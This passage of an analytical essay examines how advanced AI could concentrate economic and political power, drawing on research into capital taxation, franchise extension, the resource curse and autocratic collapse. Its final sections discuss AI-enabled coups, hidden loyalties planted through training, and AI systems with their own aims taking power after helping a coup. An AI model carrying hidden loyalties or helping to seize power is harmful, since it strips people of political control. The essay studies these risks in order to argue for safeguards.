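where A is what an additional machine earns each year when capital is already extremely abundant, δ is the share of its value that it loses each year, and ρ is the return that people want for postponing consumption. Fast progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly. If δ is 30% and ρ is 3%, machines must earn more than 33% a year indefinitely. If they ever fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

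That is a good objection to the most extreme forecast, although Albrecht points out that robots may make new machines cheaper to build, which would make the forecast's conditions easier to meet. The objection is less reassuring about power, because an economy in which a small group of owners receives 80% of all income would still be far more concentrated than today's.

People may also want some things precisely because a human makes them, such as a concert or a sports match. In a follow-up essay, Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows how even a mild preference of this kind could keep labour's share high. He supposes that people get satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and human work, L, according to

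u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human work. But people tire of these goods as they get more of them, while human work stays scarce. With one unit of human work and five units of machine-made goods per person, labour gets about 52% of spending. Doubling the machine-made goods raises labour's share to about 99%, because the goods become almost free.

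Trammell doesn't think this will happen. Land and natural beaches will stay scarce too, and governments may go on buying weapons for as long as their rivals do. Enjoying human work also takes time, which people might prefer to spend on much better machine-made entertainment. At present, Americans spend only about 1.1% of GDP on arts, entertainment and recreation. And if a few star performers earned most of the money, labour's share could stay high while typical workers got very little of it. (Wages could still rise in absolute terms even as their share of income shrank.)

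### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They would tax large inheritances most heavily, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than what they can spend themselves.

Albrecht replies that workers would pay for the tax through lower wages. Suppose savers insist on a return of 4% after tax. If returns are taxed at 50%, they will only invest in machines that earn at least 8%. Firms then use fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall until savers get their 4% again. A worldwide tax would stop investors from avoiding it by moving their money abroad, but they could still spend the money instead of saving it. In the textbook version of this argument, workers lose more in wages than the tax raises, so they would be worse off even if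 they received all the revenue.

How much this matters depends on what the tax is for. Albrecht mostly cares about workers' incomes during the decades when people still have jobs. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, and by more than it would today, but they also want to spread ownership because they think it brings power. Someone who shares that aim could reasonably accept a somewhat poorer society in exchange for wider ownership.

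A flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving, but it would leave the same few people owning the machines. Taxes on land and other natural resources are hard to avoid, but those resources generate only about 5% of the world's income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat the taxation of fully autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem, in which society decides how much of a growing stock to take now and how much to leave growing. In a simple version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or roughly 4% a year. A tax at that rate might support a population very well, but if AI capital earned 30% or more a year, it would hardly slow the growth of the largest fortunes.

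### Who could impose the tax, and when

Confiscating wealth takes a state that is stronger than the owners. The Chinese Communists began their land reform during a civil war and extended it across the country after winning, and the Union had to defeat the Confederacy to end slavery across the South. Alesina and colleagues list the Philippines, Colombia, Brazil and Mexico among many countries whose land reforms often failed to equalise holdings even in the short run. They note that such reforms are especially hard when the state is weak and the wealthy have political influence.

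Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become politically easier for as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes as a reward for hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved. But owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax. If the investor puts all new money into the other country and earns 5% a year, that country will have twice as much of the capital after around a decade. At 100% a year, it takes one year.

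Governments can pressure tax havens today because most havens are small. In 2010, the United States broke Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that would not report their American customers. But a country that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow all others and ignore such threats. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, though they call this hope "tenuous".

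Governments are best placed to impose the tax early, while they still depend on voters and no owner is too powerful to tax. But Albrecht's objection is strongest then, because most people live on wages. The objection weakens as wages matter less, but by then the owners may be beyond any government's reach, or may control the government themselves.

Spreading ownership early would avoid some of this. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for small savers to pool their money and for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. Korinek and Lockwood also consider sovereign wealth funds, through which a state invests on its citizens' behalf, and windfall clauses, under which companies promise in advance to share extraordinary profits. These measures are more like the gradual growth of home ownership and pensions than like land reform. People bought those homes and pensions out of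 their wages, so a similar spread of ownership would probably have to begin while most people still earn wages.

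## When privileged groups give up power by law

Some elites have passed laws that took away their own power. In 1831, landowners dominated both houses of the British Parliament. By 1928, Parliament had given the vote to every adult, without a revolution or an occupying army. Whether a group that controlled advanced AI would do something similar depends on why earlier elites did.

### How a passing threat can win a permanent vote

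Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argued that elites shared power because they feared losing everything. The simplest version of their model is in a later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*. A rich elite receives a share θ of all income, and everyone else receives the rest. The citizens can revolt and take the whole economy, but doing so destroys a share μ of what it produces. Revolt pays if it leaves them with more than they have now:

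1 − μ > 1 − θ, which means θ > μ

If an economy produces 100 and the elite takes half, the citizens get 50. A revolt that destroyed 30% of output would leave them with the remaining 70, so they would gain by revolting. If it destroyed 60%, they would get only 40 and would do better not to revolt, however unfair they think the arrangement is.

In the first case, the elite can save itself by handing over 20, which gives the citizens the same 70 without the fighting. In general, it has to hand over θ − μ of output, ignoring the cost of collecting taxes. In the second case, it doesn't have to hand over anything.

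Acemoglu and Robinson's cost μ includes both the destruction a revolution causes, such as burnt factories, and the difficulty of organising one, since everyone would rather let other people take the risks. Revolutionaries have often dealt with this difficulty by rewarding only those who join. The Viet Minh, the communist-led movement that fought French rule in Vietnam, gave peasants who cooperated their own land, although its leaders wanted collective farms. But mass action is hard to keep up, and the opportunity for it may come with a war or a failed harvest and disappear soon afterwards.

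This is why the citizens may hold out for a vote. Once the crowds have gone home, the elite has no reason to keep paying, and the citizens know it. Suppose they get w a year without any concession, and the most the elite can transfer to them in a year is T. The chance of a serious threat in any year is q, and citizens value next year's income at β times this year's. An elite that pays only when threatened is offering them the equivalent of a steady yearly income of

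w + T × (1 − β(1 − q))

Suppose citizens earn 50 a year, the elite can transfer another 30 to them, and they value income next year at 90% of income today. If the elite pays only when citizens threaten to revolt, and a threat arises one year in ten, its offer is worth about 56 a year to them. Revolt would give them 70, so they reject the offer. With the vote, the citizens are the majority and set taxes themselves, so they collect the 30 every year and have 80. The elite gives them the vote because they would not believe a smaller promise.

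If a threat arises eight years in ten, the elite's offer is worth about 75, and the citizens accept it without getting the vote. A better-organised working class may therefore be less likely to win democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Its rulers built a welfare state and kept real power away from parliament until 1919, while Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended the vote.

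Land redistribution can also be a lasting concession. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, both under the threat of communism. Both countries were relatively equal afterwards, and neither became democratic until much later.

The original model assumes that the elite can never take the vote back. In a later paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson dropped that assumption. Democracy redistributes income, which gives the rich a reason to stage a coup, so very unequal societies may alternate between democracy and elite rule.

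### Were elites really afraid?

British politicians sometimes said openly that they were reforming to preserve the existing order. Introducing the reform bill that became law in 1832, the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Farm labourers had rioted across the countryside the year before. The next big extension of the vote, in 1867, followed riots in London's Hyde Park. In Sweden, conservatives gave way in 1918 amid mass protests, with revolutions under way in Russia and Germany.

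You can find a riot before almost any reform, though, so these examples could mislead. For a fairer test, Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked at revolutions in nearby countries. Nobody can measure the threat of revolution directly, but a revolution nearby makes both rulers and their opponents think that one could succeed at home. In March 1848, for instance, the Danish king saw revolution spread across central Europe and promised a wider franchise before it reached Copenhagen.

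Aidt and Jensen compared revolutions abroad with franchise reforms at home between 1820 and 1938. In twelve Western European countries, each additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a 75% rise in the odds of a major suffrage reform that year. Such reforms were rare, so the chance in any one year stayed fairly low. If the normal odds were 1 to 30, for example, they would rise to about 1 to 17. The effect was stronger in countries closer to the revolution, which is what we would expect if news of the danger prompted reform. It was weaker in countries with more unequal incomes, presumably because the rich there had more to lose from democracy and chose to resist it.

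This is good evidence that fear played a part, although revolution and reform might share a cause that Aidt and Jensen could not observe. They calculate that, to explain the whole result, unobserved differences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the ones they controlled for, which included income, schooling and war.

Elites may agree to reform because they expect to gain from it, as well as out of fear. A governing party, for example, may hope that new voters will be grateful. In 1867 the Conservative Benjamin Disraeli passed a more radical bill than the Liberal one he had just helped to defeat. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that he did it for votes, because it enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the Conservative countryside, and his party lost the next election. The 1884 reform fits the electoral explanation better, because at least one senior Liberal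 expected it to give his party a majority. Adam Przeworski's worldwide study *Conquered or Granted?* suggests that poorer men gained the vote in response to revolutionary threats, while women mostly gained it because parties were competing for support.

Governments may also extend the vote in exchange for military service. Aidt and Jensen found that war was associated with a rise of three or four percentage points in the share of people who could vote, but did not help predict when major reforms would happen.

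### Transitions that nobody intended

All these accounts assume that rulers knew what they were doing. In *Democracy by mistake*, the political scientist Daniel Treisman (2020) examined 270 moves towards democracy between 1800 and 2015 and concluded that most of the rulers did not. He judged whether each case fitted any of five theories of deliberate reform and whether the ruler had made a serious error along the way. His results vary with the definition of democracy, so the figures here are averages over eight definitions.

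| Reason for deliberate reform | Share of cases it fits |
|---|---|
| Compromise after a long deadlock | 16% |
| Promise to redistribute, to prevent revolution | 5% |
| Winning new voters for the ruling party | 5% |
| Motivating citizens to fight | 5% |
| Reducing patronage | 2% |
| At least one of these | 29% |

By contrast, at least one mistake probably contributed in 74% of cases. (Some cases involve both.) Rulers alienated their own armies, shot protesters and enraged the wider public, or called votes they lost. Chile's dictator Augusto Pinochet was so sure of winning a referendum on his rule that his team tried to make fraud impossible. Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands assuming Britain would not fight.

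Unrest preceded at least three-quarters of the transitions, which seems to support Acemoglu and Robinson's argument. But in many cases the crowds or the army removed the ruler, and someone else introduced democracy. In others, the protesters wanted something other than redistribution. Treisman found that deliberate reform was most common before 1927, the period that includes most of the European cases Acemoglu and Robinson had in mind.

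Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers count. Treisman looks for large jumps in democracy, while Aidt and Jensen look for any widening of the franchise to new classes of men, and frightened elites have tended to concede as little as they could. Treisman also defines "mistake" broadly, as any choice that was worse for the ruler than some feasible alternative, and such choices are much easier to spot afterwards. He studied only rulers who lost control, so we can't tell from his count how many others made similar mistakes and kept it. Still, if he is even roughly right, deliberate concession is a minor route to democracy, and much of historical self-correction depends on rulers misjudging their position.

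### Britain's hereditary lawmakers

A privileged group can take a very long time to give up power, even after it has lost the argument for keeping it. Until 1911, the House of Lords, most of whose members had inherited their seats, could veto any bill. In 1909 it rejected a budget that taxed land. The Liberal government fought two elections over the dispute, and King George V agreed to create enough new Liberal peers to outvote the existing ones if necessary. Faced with this threat, the Lords passed the Parliament Act 1911 by 131 votes to 114.

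The Parliament Act 1911 replaced the House of Lords' veto with a power to delay most bills for about two years, which a later law cut to one. In the preamble, Parliament stated that it intended to replace the Lords with a chamber based on popular instead of hereditary membership, but could not do so immediately.

In 1958 a Conservative government began appointing members to the House of Lords for life, including the first women. These life peers could not pass on their seats, but the hereditary peers kept theirs. Parliament did not remove most of the hereditary peers until 1999, when more than 600 lost their seats. As a compromise, the government let 92 stay until it had agreed on a wider reform. According to the House of Lords Library, when one of them died or retired, a by-election filled the place with another hereditary peer. A 2016 by-election had seven candidates and three electors.

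The temporary arrangement lasted over 26 years. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* became law on 18 March and ended the remaining hereditary seats on 29 April. Eighty-five hereditary peers were still sitting when Parliament passed the bill in March. All were men aged 39 to 95, and one had been a member for more than 63 years. Twenty-nine of them then received life peerages, partly because the Conservative opposition said it relied on their experience. They can stay for life, but their children will not inherit the seats.

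The peers' resistance explains some of the 115 years between the declaration and the final removal. In 1999 they could still disrupt the government's other business, and they used that threat to bargain for the 92 places. But for most of the century, the bigger obstacle was that people who wanted them gone disagreed about what should replace them. In 1969 Michael Foot, who wanted to abolish the Lords, and Enoch Powell, who wanted to leave it alone, together blocked a reform bill by prolonging the debate. In 2012 the government dropped a plan for a mostly elected chamber after 91 Conservative MPs voted against it. MPs had reason to fear a second chamber that could also claim to speak for the voters, and prime ministers benefited from one that they could fill themselves.

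The hereditary peers also had little power left to lose by the time they were removed. They had lost most of it in 1911, under a credible threat, and by 2026 they held about a tenth of the seats in a chamber that could usually only delay bills. Voters did not gain even that remaining power. In *Hereditary peers have left the Lords for the last time* (2026), Doug Cowan of the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for an elected chamber, points out that prime ministers still have a huge influence over who gets a seat.

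### If states no longer need their citizens

Elites fear strikes because they need workers. Governments have also needed taxpayers and, in wartime, soldiers. Two works from 2025 argue that AI could end this dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how economies, cultures and states could drift away from human interests once they no longer need people to take part. This could happen without a coup or any AI system disobeying its instructions. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that powerful people and institutions have much less reason to invest in everyone else if they earn their income from AI instead of human labour.

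David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, explained the political argument in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He thinks Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because educated, free citizens made their countries richer and stronger in war. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Without jobs, he argues, people would have only activism left, and far more time for it. Duvenaud expects governments to respond by restricting protest, since they would no longer need people to move about freely and get to work.

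Being needed has never been enough on its own to win a group political power. Medieval lords needed their serfs, and the planters of the American South needed the people they enslaved, but neither the serfs nor the enslaved people got a vote in return. Workers gained political power when they were both useful and able to organise, so losing their usefulness would remove one of those conditions. The evidence that military service won people rights is also weaker than Duvenaud's account suggests, since Treisman found few rulers who granted rights in order to raise an army.

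A critical essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax away more than half of them. Duvenaud is less sure that ownership would protect anyone. England's aristocrats owned the land and had the best political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they largely missed out on the wealth it created.

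But the essay accepts that states would lose their incentive to look after citizens, and that power could end up with a fairly small group of capital owners, executives and officials. It denies only that this group would lose control too. It also suggests that society could deal with the problems as they appear, because they would develop slowly. That seems optimistic for everyone outside the group, since their ability to demand a remedy would shrink as the problems developed.

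### What oil states show

Some governments already depend mostly on income that their citizens do not produce. Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the idea that countries with a lot of oil or minerals tend to end up with worse governments. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, buy loyalty and pay for a large security force.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for other differences. But countries that depend on oil may have had weak institutions before they produced any. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods. They found that countries did not become more autocratic as they relied more on resources,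 and in many of their tests, countries became less autocratic.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the oil curse began only around the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits. After governments nationalised the industry, the money went to the rulers, and oil seemed to hold back democracy. If they are right, the effect of AI will depend a good deal on who collects the income from it. Governments that own the most valuable AI systems could resemble the oil monarchies. If private companies keep the profits, governments might still depend on taxes, but mostly from those few companies.

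In *Crude Democracy* (2008), Thad Dunning argued that oil can even help democracy where private wealth is very unequal. Oil revenue lets a government spend on the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less to fear from elections. He used Venezuela, which became democratic in 1958, as a leading example. Public income from AI could reassure the elite in the same way, but only if it didn't come from their own fortunes. If their wealth consists of the AI systems, voters would want to tax those systems.

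The Gulf monarchies also suggest that citizens can live well without being needed. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the private-sector work, and citizens receive generous public benefits but have very little say in government. But these states are milder cases than the one Drago and Laine have in mind, because they still need people to staff their armies and ministries, and a fall in the oil price can force their rulers to bargain.

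### Running the model again with AI

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, AI would probably make revolt more attractive by raising the elite's share of income. But it could also make revolt harder, for instance through automated surveillance and policing, or more destructive, if a revolt wrecked the machines that produced nearly everything. In this table, the economy always produces 100, and the AI figures are only illustrations.

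| Case | Elite share, θ | Cost of revolt, μ | Citizens now | Citizens after revolt | Smallest concession that prevents revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt is cheap | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Revolt is costly | 0.5 | 0.6 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| AI raises inequality only | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| AI raises both | 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

If AI changed only inequality, the elite would have to concede three times as much as before, which would be a kind of self-correction. But θ cannot exceed 1, so once μ is close to 1, no amount of inequality makes revolt worthwhile, and the elite can keep everything. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether AI makes revolt impractical.

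In Aidt and Jensen's version of the model, rulers who face a threat compare what they would lose by repressing it with what they expect to lose under democracy, and they extend the vote only if repression would lose them more. AI could make them more likely to choose repression. It could reduce what they lose by repressing, partly because machines would not refuse orders as soldiers sometimes do, and it would give the owners of a mostly automated economy far more to lose from an election.

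The model leaves out some grounds for hope because it treats an extra dollar as equally valuable to everyone, however rich they are. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, an owner might give away a few per cent of it without noticing, and that could make everyone else very comfortable. But the owners could stop paying whenever they liked, and comfortable people have less reason to risk their lives in a revolt, so this generosity might also reduce the pressure to share power.

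Rulers may also go on making mistakes. Many of the blunders Treisman describes came from bad information, because frightened people lie to pollsters and officials hide bad news from their rulers. An AI system that monitored private conversations could show a ruler how unpopular he was, and a good AI adviser might have talked Argentina's generals out of invading the Falklands. But a ruler who wants flattery could presumably get it from AI systems too.

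Most people still have bargaining power today. If they expected to lose it for good, q in the earlier formula would fall to zero after the present threat had passed. In the model, a promise to share AI profits would then be worth about 53 a year to them, barely more than the 50 they would get with no promise. By this logic, people should ask for something the owners can't easily withdraw.

In the nineteenth century, privileged groups gave up power by extending the vote, which most adults in democracies now have. The vote lasted because taking it away would have been dangerous, since the state needed the labour and cooperation of the people who would have resisted. Laws can outlast the power that produced them, as the hereditary peers' seats in the House of Lords did for more than a century. But the peers kept those seats partly because the seats mattered so little. The owners of an automated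 economy would have much more to gain from taking the vote from people who could use it to tax them than anyone had to gain from removing the peers.

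## How autocratic regimes fall: insiders, coups and succession

Autocrats who never share power with their citizens can still lose it to their colleagues. Rivals tried to remove the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1957 and failed. In October 1964, the other Soviet leaders called him back from holiday and forced him to retire. The public took no part, and the Communist Party kept power for another 27 years.

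More than half of all exits by autocrats between 1946 and 2008 broke the constitutional rules, and members of the ruling elite organised over two-thirds of those. These figures come from the political scientist Milan Svolik and are cited in *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014).

### Why rulers need supporters

Anyone who commands a ruler's troops or collects his taxes has some power to use against him. Medieval kings had this problem as soon as their kingdoms grew too large for the royal household to manage.

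Supporters stay loyal partly because switching sides is a gamble. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built a theory of government around this idea in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In a simplified version, a ruler needs W supporters and can choose them from S candidates. Someone who helps a challenger win has only about a W/S chance of a place in the new inner circle, so it pays to stay loyal as long as

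g > (W/S) × G

where g is what the ruler gives each supporter and G is what a place in the new circle would be worth. If the ruler needs 100 supporters and has 1,000 candidates, he only has to offer each one a little over a tenth of G. If he needs ten, a little over a hundredth is enough. So the fewer people a ruler needs, the less he has to pay for their loyalty.

Plotting is also dangerous. Plotters may go to prison or die if they fail, and even if they succeed, they may lose the power struggle that follows. Most insiders would rather keep what they have, as long as the ruler keeps rewarding them.

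Rulers are most vulnerable early on. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), an interview about Russia, the political scientist Erica Frantz says that dictators who rule personally may fall to a coup in their first years, before they have purged their rivals. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) cites Svolik's finding that the longer a dictator has been in office, the less likely his inner circle is to remove him. The Soviet Union fits this pattern. Its leadership ousted Georgy Malenkov after about two years and Khrushchev after nine, while Stalin and Leonid Brezhnev, who ruled the longest, died in office.

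### What happened to 280 regimes

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It records when and how each one fell, how many people died and what replaced it. A change of leader alone doesn't count as a fall. Egypt's regime survived the assassination of President Anwar Sadat in 1981 because Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over.

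Autocratic leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long. Only about 45% of leadership changes also ended the regime. When a regime fell, another autocracy replaced it more than half the time, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

How autocratic regimes fall depends heavily on who holds power inside them. Under military rule, a group of officers governs together and can restrain the leader. Leaders of these regimes had a 16% to 20% chance of losing office each year, the highest rate of any type. In a personalist dictatorship, one man controls policy and appointments, and he has often jailed or killed the officers who might have restrained him. He and his regime tend to fall together. Both types may rely on equally small circles, so the sizes of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S) can't explain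 the difference on their own. Whether the people in the circle can act together also matters.

Military regimes were the only type more likely to give way to democracy than to another autocracy. Officers can negotiate their exit from government and return to the army. Personalist dictators have more to fear from losing power. Of those who lost it, 69% faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of the leaders of ruling parties. They therefore have good reason to hold on until forced out, and force played a part in the end of more than 80% of personalist regimes.

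Fewer than one in five of the regimes that fell to force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or a rule change by insiders. Geddes and colleagues caution that they didn't control for other differences between these countries, so force may not be the cause. But they count coups as force, so it's hard to see the typical coup as a step towards sharing power.

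### Turning failure rates into half-lives

Monarchies had about a 2% chance of collapsing each year, and military regimes about 13%. If those rates never changed, half of the monarchies would be gone after about 34 years and half of the military regimes after about five. The median for all types was 14 years, which is what a constant rate of roughly 5% a year would give. (The figure for monarchies rests on few cases. Twelve collapsed during the period, and seven were still in power at the end.)

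Failure rates decline as regimes age partly because the fragile ones fall first. If half the regimes in a group have a 13% chance of falling each year and the other half have a 2% chance, 7.5% of the group falls in the first year. After twenty years, more than nine-tenths of the survivors are from the durable half, and the yearly rate has dropped to about 3%, although no individual regime has become safer. A half-life calculated from young regimes would therefore make old ones look far more fragile than they are.

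In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) studied more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, from 1789 to 2016. They found that breakdowns rise and fall in cycles and were especially frequent from the start of the First World War until a few years after the Cold War. Regimes were also more likely to break down in poor countries, when the economy was doing badly, and when they mixed democratic and autocratic features.

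The same history can also give a much shorter half-life if researchers count smaller changes as the end of a regime. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran under the shahs as a single regime from 1925 to 1979, while Djuve and colleagues start a new one after the British and Soviet invasion of 1941 and another after the coup of 1953. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 periods of democracy.

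Even with a single definition, the average for 1946 to 2010 may be a poor guide to the present. Military regimes fell fastest and most often gave way to democracy, but they have become rare. They made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, and their share later dropped below 10%, according to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*.

### Does tyranny end when the tyrant dies?

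Frantz has extended the regime data to 2019. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz used the longer series to study rulers who had been in power for at least 20 years, excluding monarchs and anyone whose rule ended before 1992.

| Rulers in power for at least 20 years | Share of exits through death in office | Democracy within a year of any exit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 24% |
| Personalist rulers | 40% | 20% |
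| Personalist rulers aged 65 or over | 50% | 8% |

Coups removed only 10% of all these long-serving rulers, while protests removed 24%. Democracy followed 48% of exits by rulers who had held power for less than 20 years. The last group in the table is small, so its 8% may represent only one or two countries, but the figures all suggest that democracy is less likely after longer rule. The rulers who last longest tend to weaken the parties, courts and officials that a democracy would need.

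The two researchers also studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, which summarises the study, the regime survived through the following year in 87% of cases. After all other kinds of exit, it did so in only 43%. (An article by the same researchers that Madan reposted gives 92% for deaths up to 2014, apparently for the same number of cases.)

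When Islam Karimov died in 2016 after 25 years as president of Uzbekistan, the prime minister took over instead of the chairman of the Senate, who was next in line under the constitution, and little else happened. Good Authority describes this as broadly typical. Everyone who benefits from a regime has a strong reason to agree quickly on a successor who will protect their privileges, and a natural death gives the opposition no movement to build on.

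This is good evidence against the common belief that autocratic regimes fall when their rulers die. But comparing death with other ways rulers lose power makes it look less dangerous to the regime than it is. Many coups and civil wars aim to destroy the regime, so we would expect fewer regimes to survive them. It seems fairer to compare a ruler's death with an ordinary year, in which roughly 5% of regimes fall. If 13% fall by the end of the year after a death, the death probably raises the risk, but most regimes still survive it.

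A new ruler can also change how a regime behaves. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially if he had ruled for a long time. Some of this is probably a return to normal, because long-serving rulers tend to become more repressive towards the end. Still, Khrushchev's Soviet Union was much less dangerous to live in than Stalin's, even though the same party ran it.

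### How monarchies made succession safer

Rulers' deaths used to be more disruptive. A study of monarchs in 28 European states over 800 years found that the risk of civil war rose substantially after a natural death, according to the abstract that Opalo (2020) quotes in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*. Natural deaths make a good test because their timing has little to do with politics.

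If an ageing ruler has no heir, his supporters can't expect the regime to reward them after he dies, so they start to prepare for the fight over who comes next. But if he names an heir, he gives that person both a reason to want him gone and the standing to attract allies, which political scientists call the crown-prince problem. In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 but remained head of the country's security council. Three years later, during mass protests, the successor forced him out of that post.

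Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eases both problems because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is usually young enough to wait. To test this, Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with election by the nobility and with agnatic seniority, under which the ruler's eldest brother inherits. The last column shows a rough yearly risk of being deposed, calculated as the share of monarchs who were deposed divided by the average length of reign.

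| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor | Depositions per 100 years of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years | 0.7 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years | 4.0 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years | 6.3 |

A brother nearly as old as the king may not outlive him, so he has reason to seize the throne rather than wait, and the kings whose brothers stood next in line fared worst. But these raw figures probably exaggerate the effect of the succession rule, because primogeniture spread during centuries in which European monarchs were becoming safer anyway. The murder rate among monarchs fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. Parliaments also spread and may have given nobles less reason to rebel. Kokkonen and Sundell accounted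 for parliaments and general trends, and also compared monarchs of the same state under different succession rules. They still conclude that primogeniture made a monarch substantially less likely to lose his throne.

The disadvantage of primogeniture was that the eldest son might be a child or a fool. Election and seniority tended to produce adults who could lead an army, which helps explain why so many states had used them. But by 1801, every European monarchy had either adopted primogeniture or fallen to foreign enemies.

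Ruling parties have found their own ways to manage succession. Mexico's PRI, for example, passed the presidency peacefully from one leader to the next for decades. A ruler's death gives other groups a chance to take power mainly when the regime has no accepted way to replace him, and the people around him have good reason to create one.

### If AI replaces soldiers and officials

A ruler who needed almost nobody would have little to fear from insiders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make this possible. The systems they describe would outperform the best human experts at skills such as strategic planning and weapons development, and could control robots able to do a soldier's job. A leader could use these systems to replace the officers, officials and workers whose cooperation he would otherwise need. After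 taking power, he could also replace the allies who had helped him.

In the loyalty formula, W would shrink towards zero. Autocrats last an average of seven years before someone ousts them. If insiders are responsible for two-thirds of ousters and AI prevented all of those, the average would triple to roughly 21 years. The true effect could be larger, because other ways of removing rulers also depend on insiders. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that when protesters drive out a long-serving ruler, it is usually because the security forces refused to protect him or stepped in to remove him.

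Established democracies could also lose a safeguard against coups. Military coups are rare there because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal as well. Davidson and colleagues worry that a head of state could use his formal authority over the armed forces to demand machines that obey him personally. In a war, a government might deploy them before testing them properly.

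They don't think AI systems would obey one person by default. There would be pressure to make military systems follow the law, and a machine that refused unlawful orders could be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. In its constitution for Claude, for instance, Anthropic asks the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately.

But soldiers can refuse one by one, while copies of the same AI model will tend to make the same choice. Suppose that a coup needs ten commanders, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one refuses is

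1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89%. If ten copies of one model replace the commanders and all decide alike, the chance stays at 20%. A well-designed model could refuse far more reliably than that, but then everything depends on the design and on who can change it. This is a good reason for armies to buy AI systems from several independent suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. Obedience to the law would also protect people much less in an existing autocracy, where the ruler can often rewrite the law.

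A ruler may not be able to trust the machines either. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI system has the aims its developers intended, and someone with access to its training could give it a hidden loyalty. A cautious dictator might therefore keep human officers to watch the machines and engineers to watch the officers. The engineers could then become the new inner circle, with the same power to remove him that generals have now. That would preserve some of the check insiders place on a ruler, at least until AI systems could do the engineers' work too. It would not help much if the machines had aims of their own. Davidson and colleagues think such systems might help someone carry out a successful coup and then take power from that person.

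Armies may also automate slowly. Generals tend to be careful with weapons they don't fully control, and human soldiers can resist a coup as long as they make up most of the army. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition between states will push armies to automate faster, and that a coup doesn't need the whole army, as Dahomey and Ghana showed. But someone with a small robot force would still need the human soldiers to stand aside and the civil service to keep working. Slow automation would therefore give a country real protection while it lasted, and time to decide who should command the machines.

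Davidson and colleagues believe that good preparation could make the risk very low. They propose, among other things, that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Rulers' need for human soldiers and officials has limited their power. Laws and technical safeguards would have to provide that limit instead, and people would need to put them in place before AI took over the work.

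### Aims that outlast the ruler

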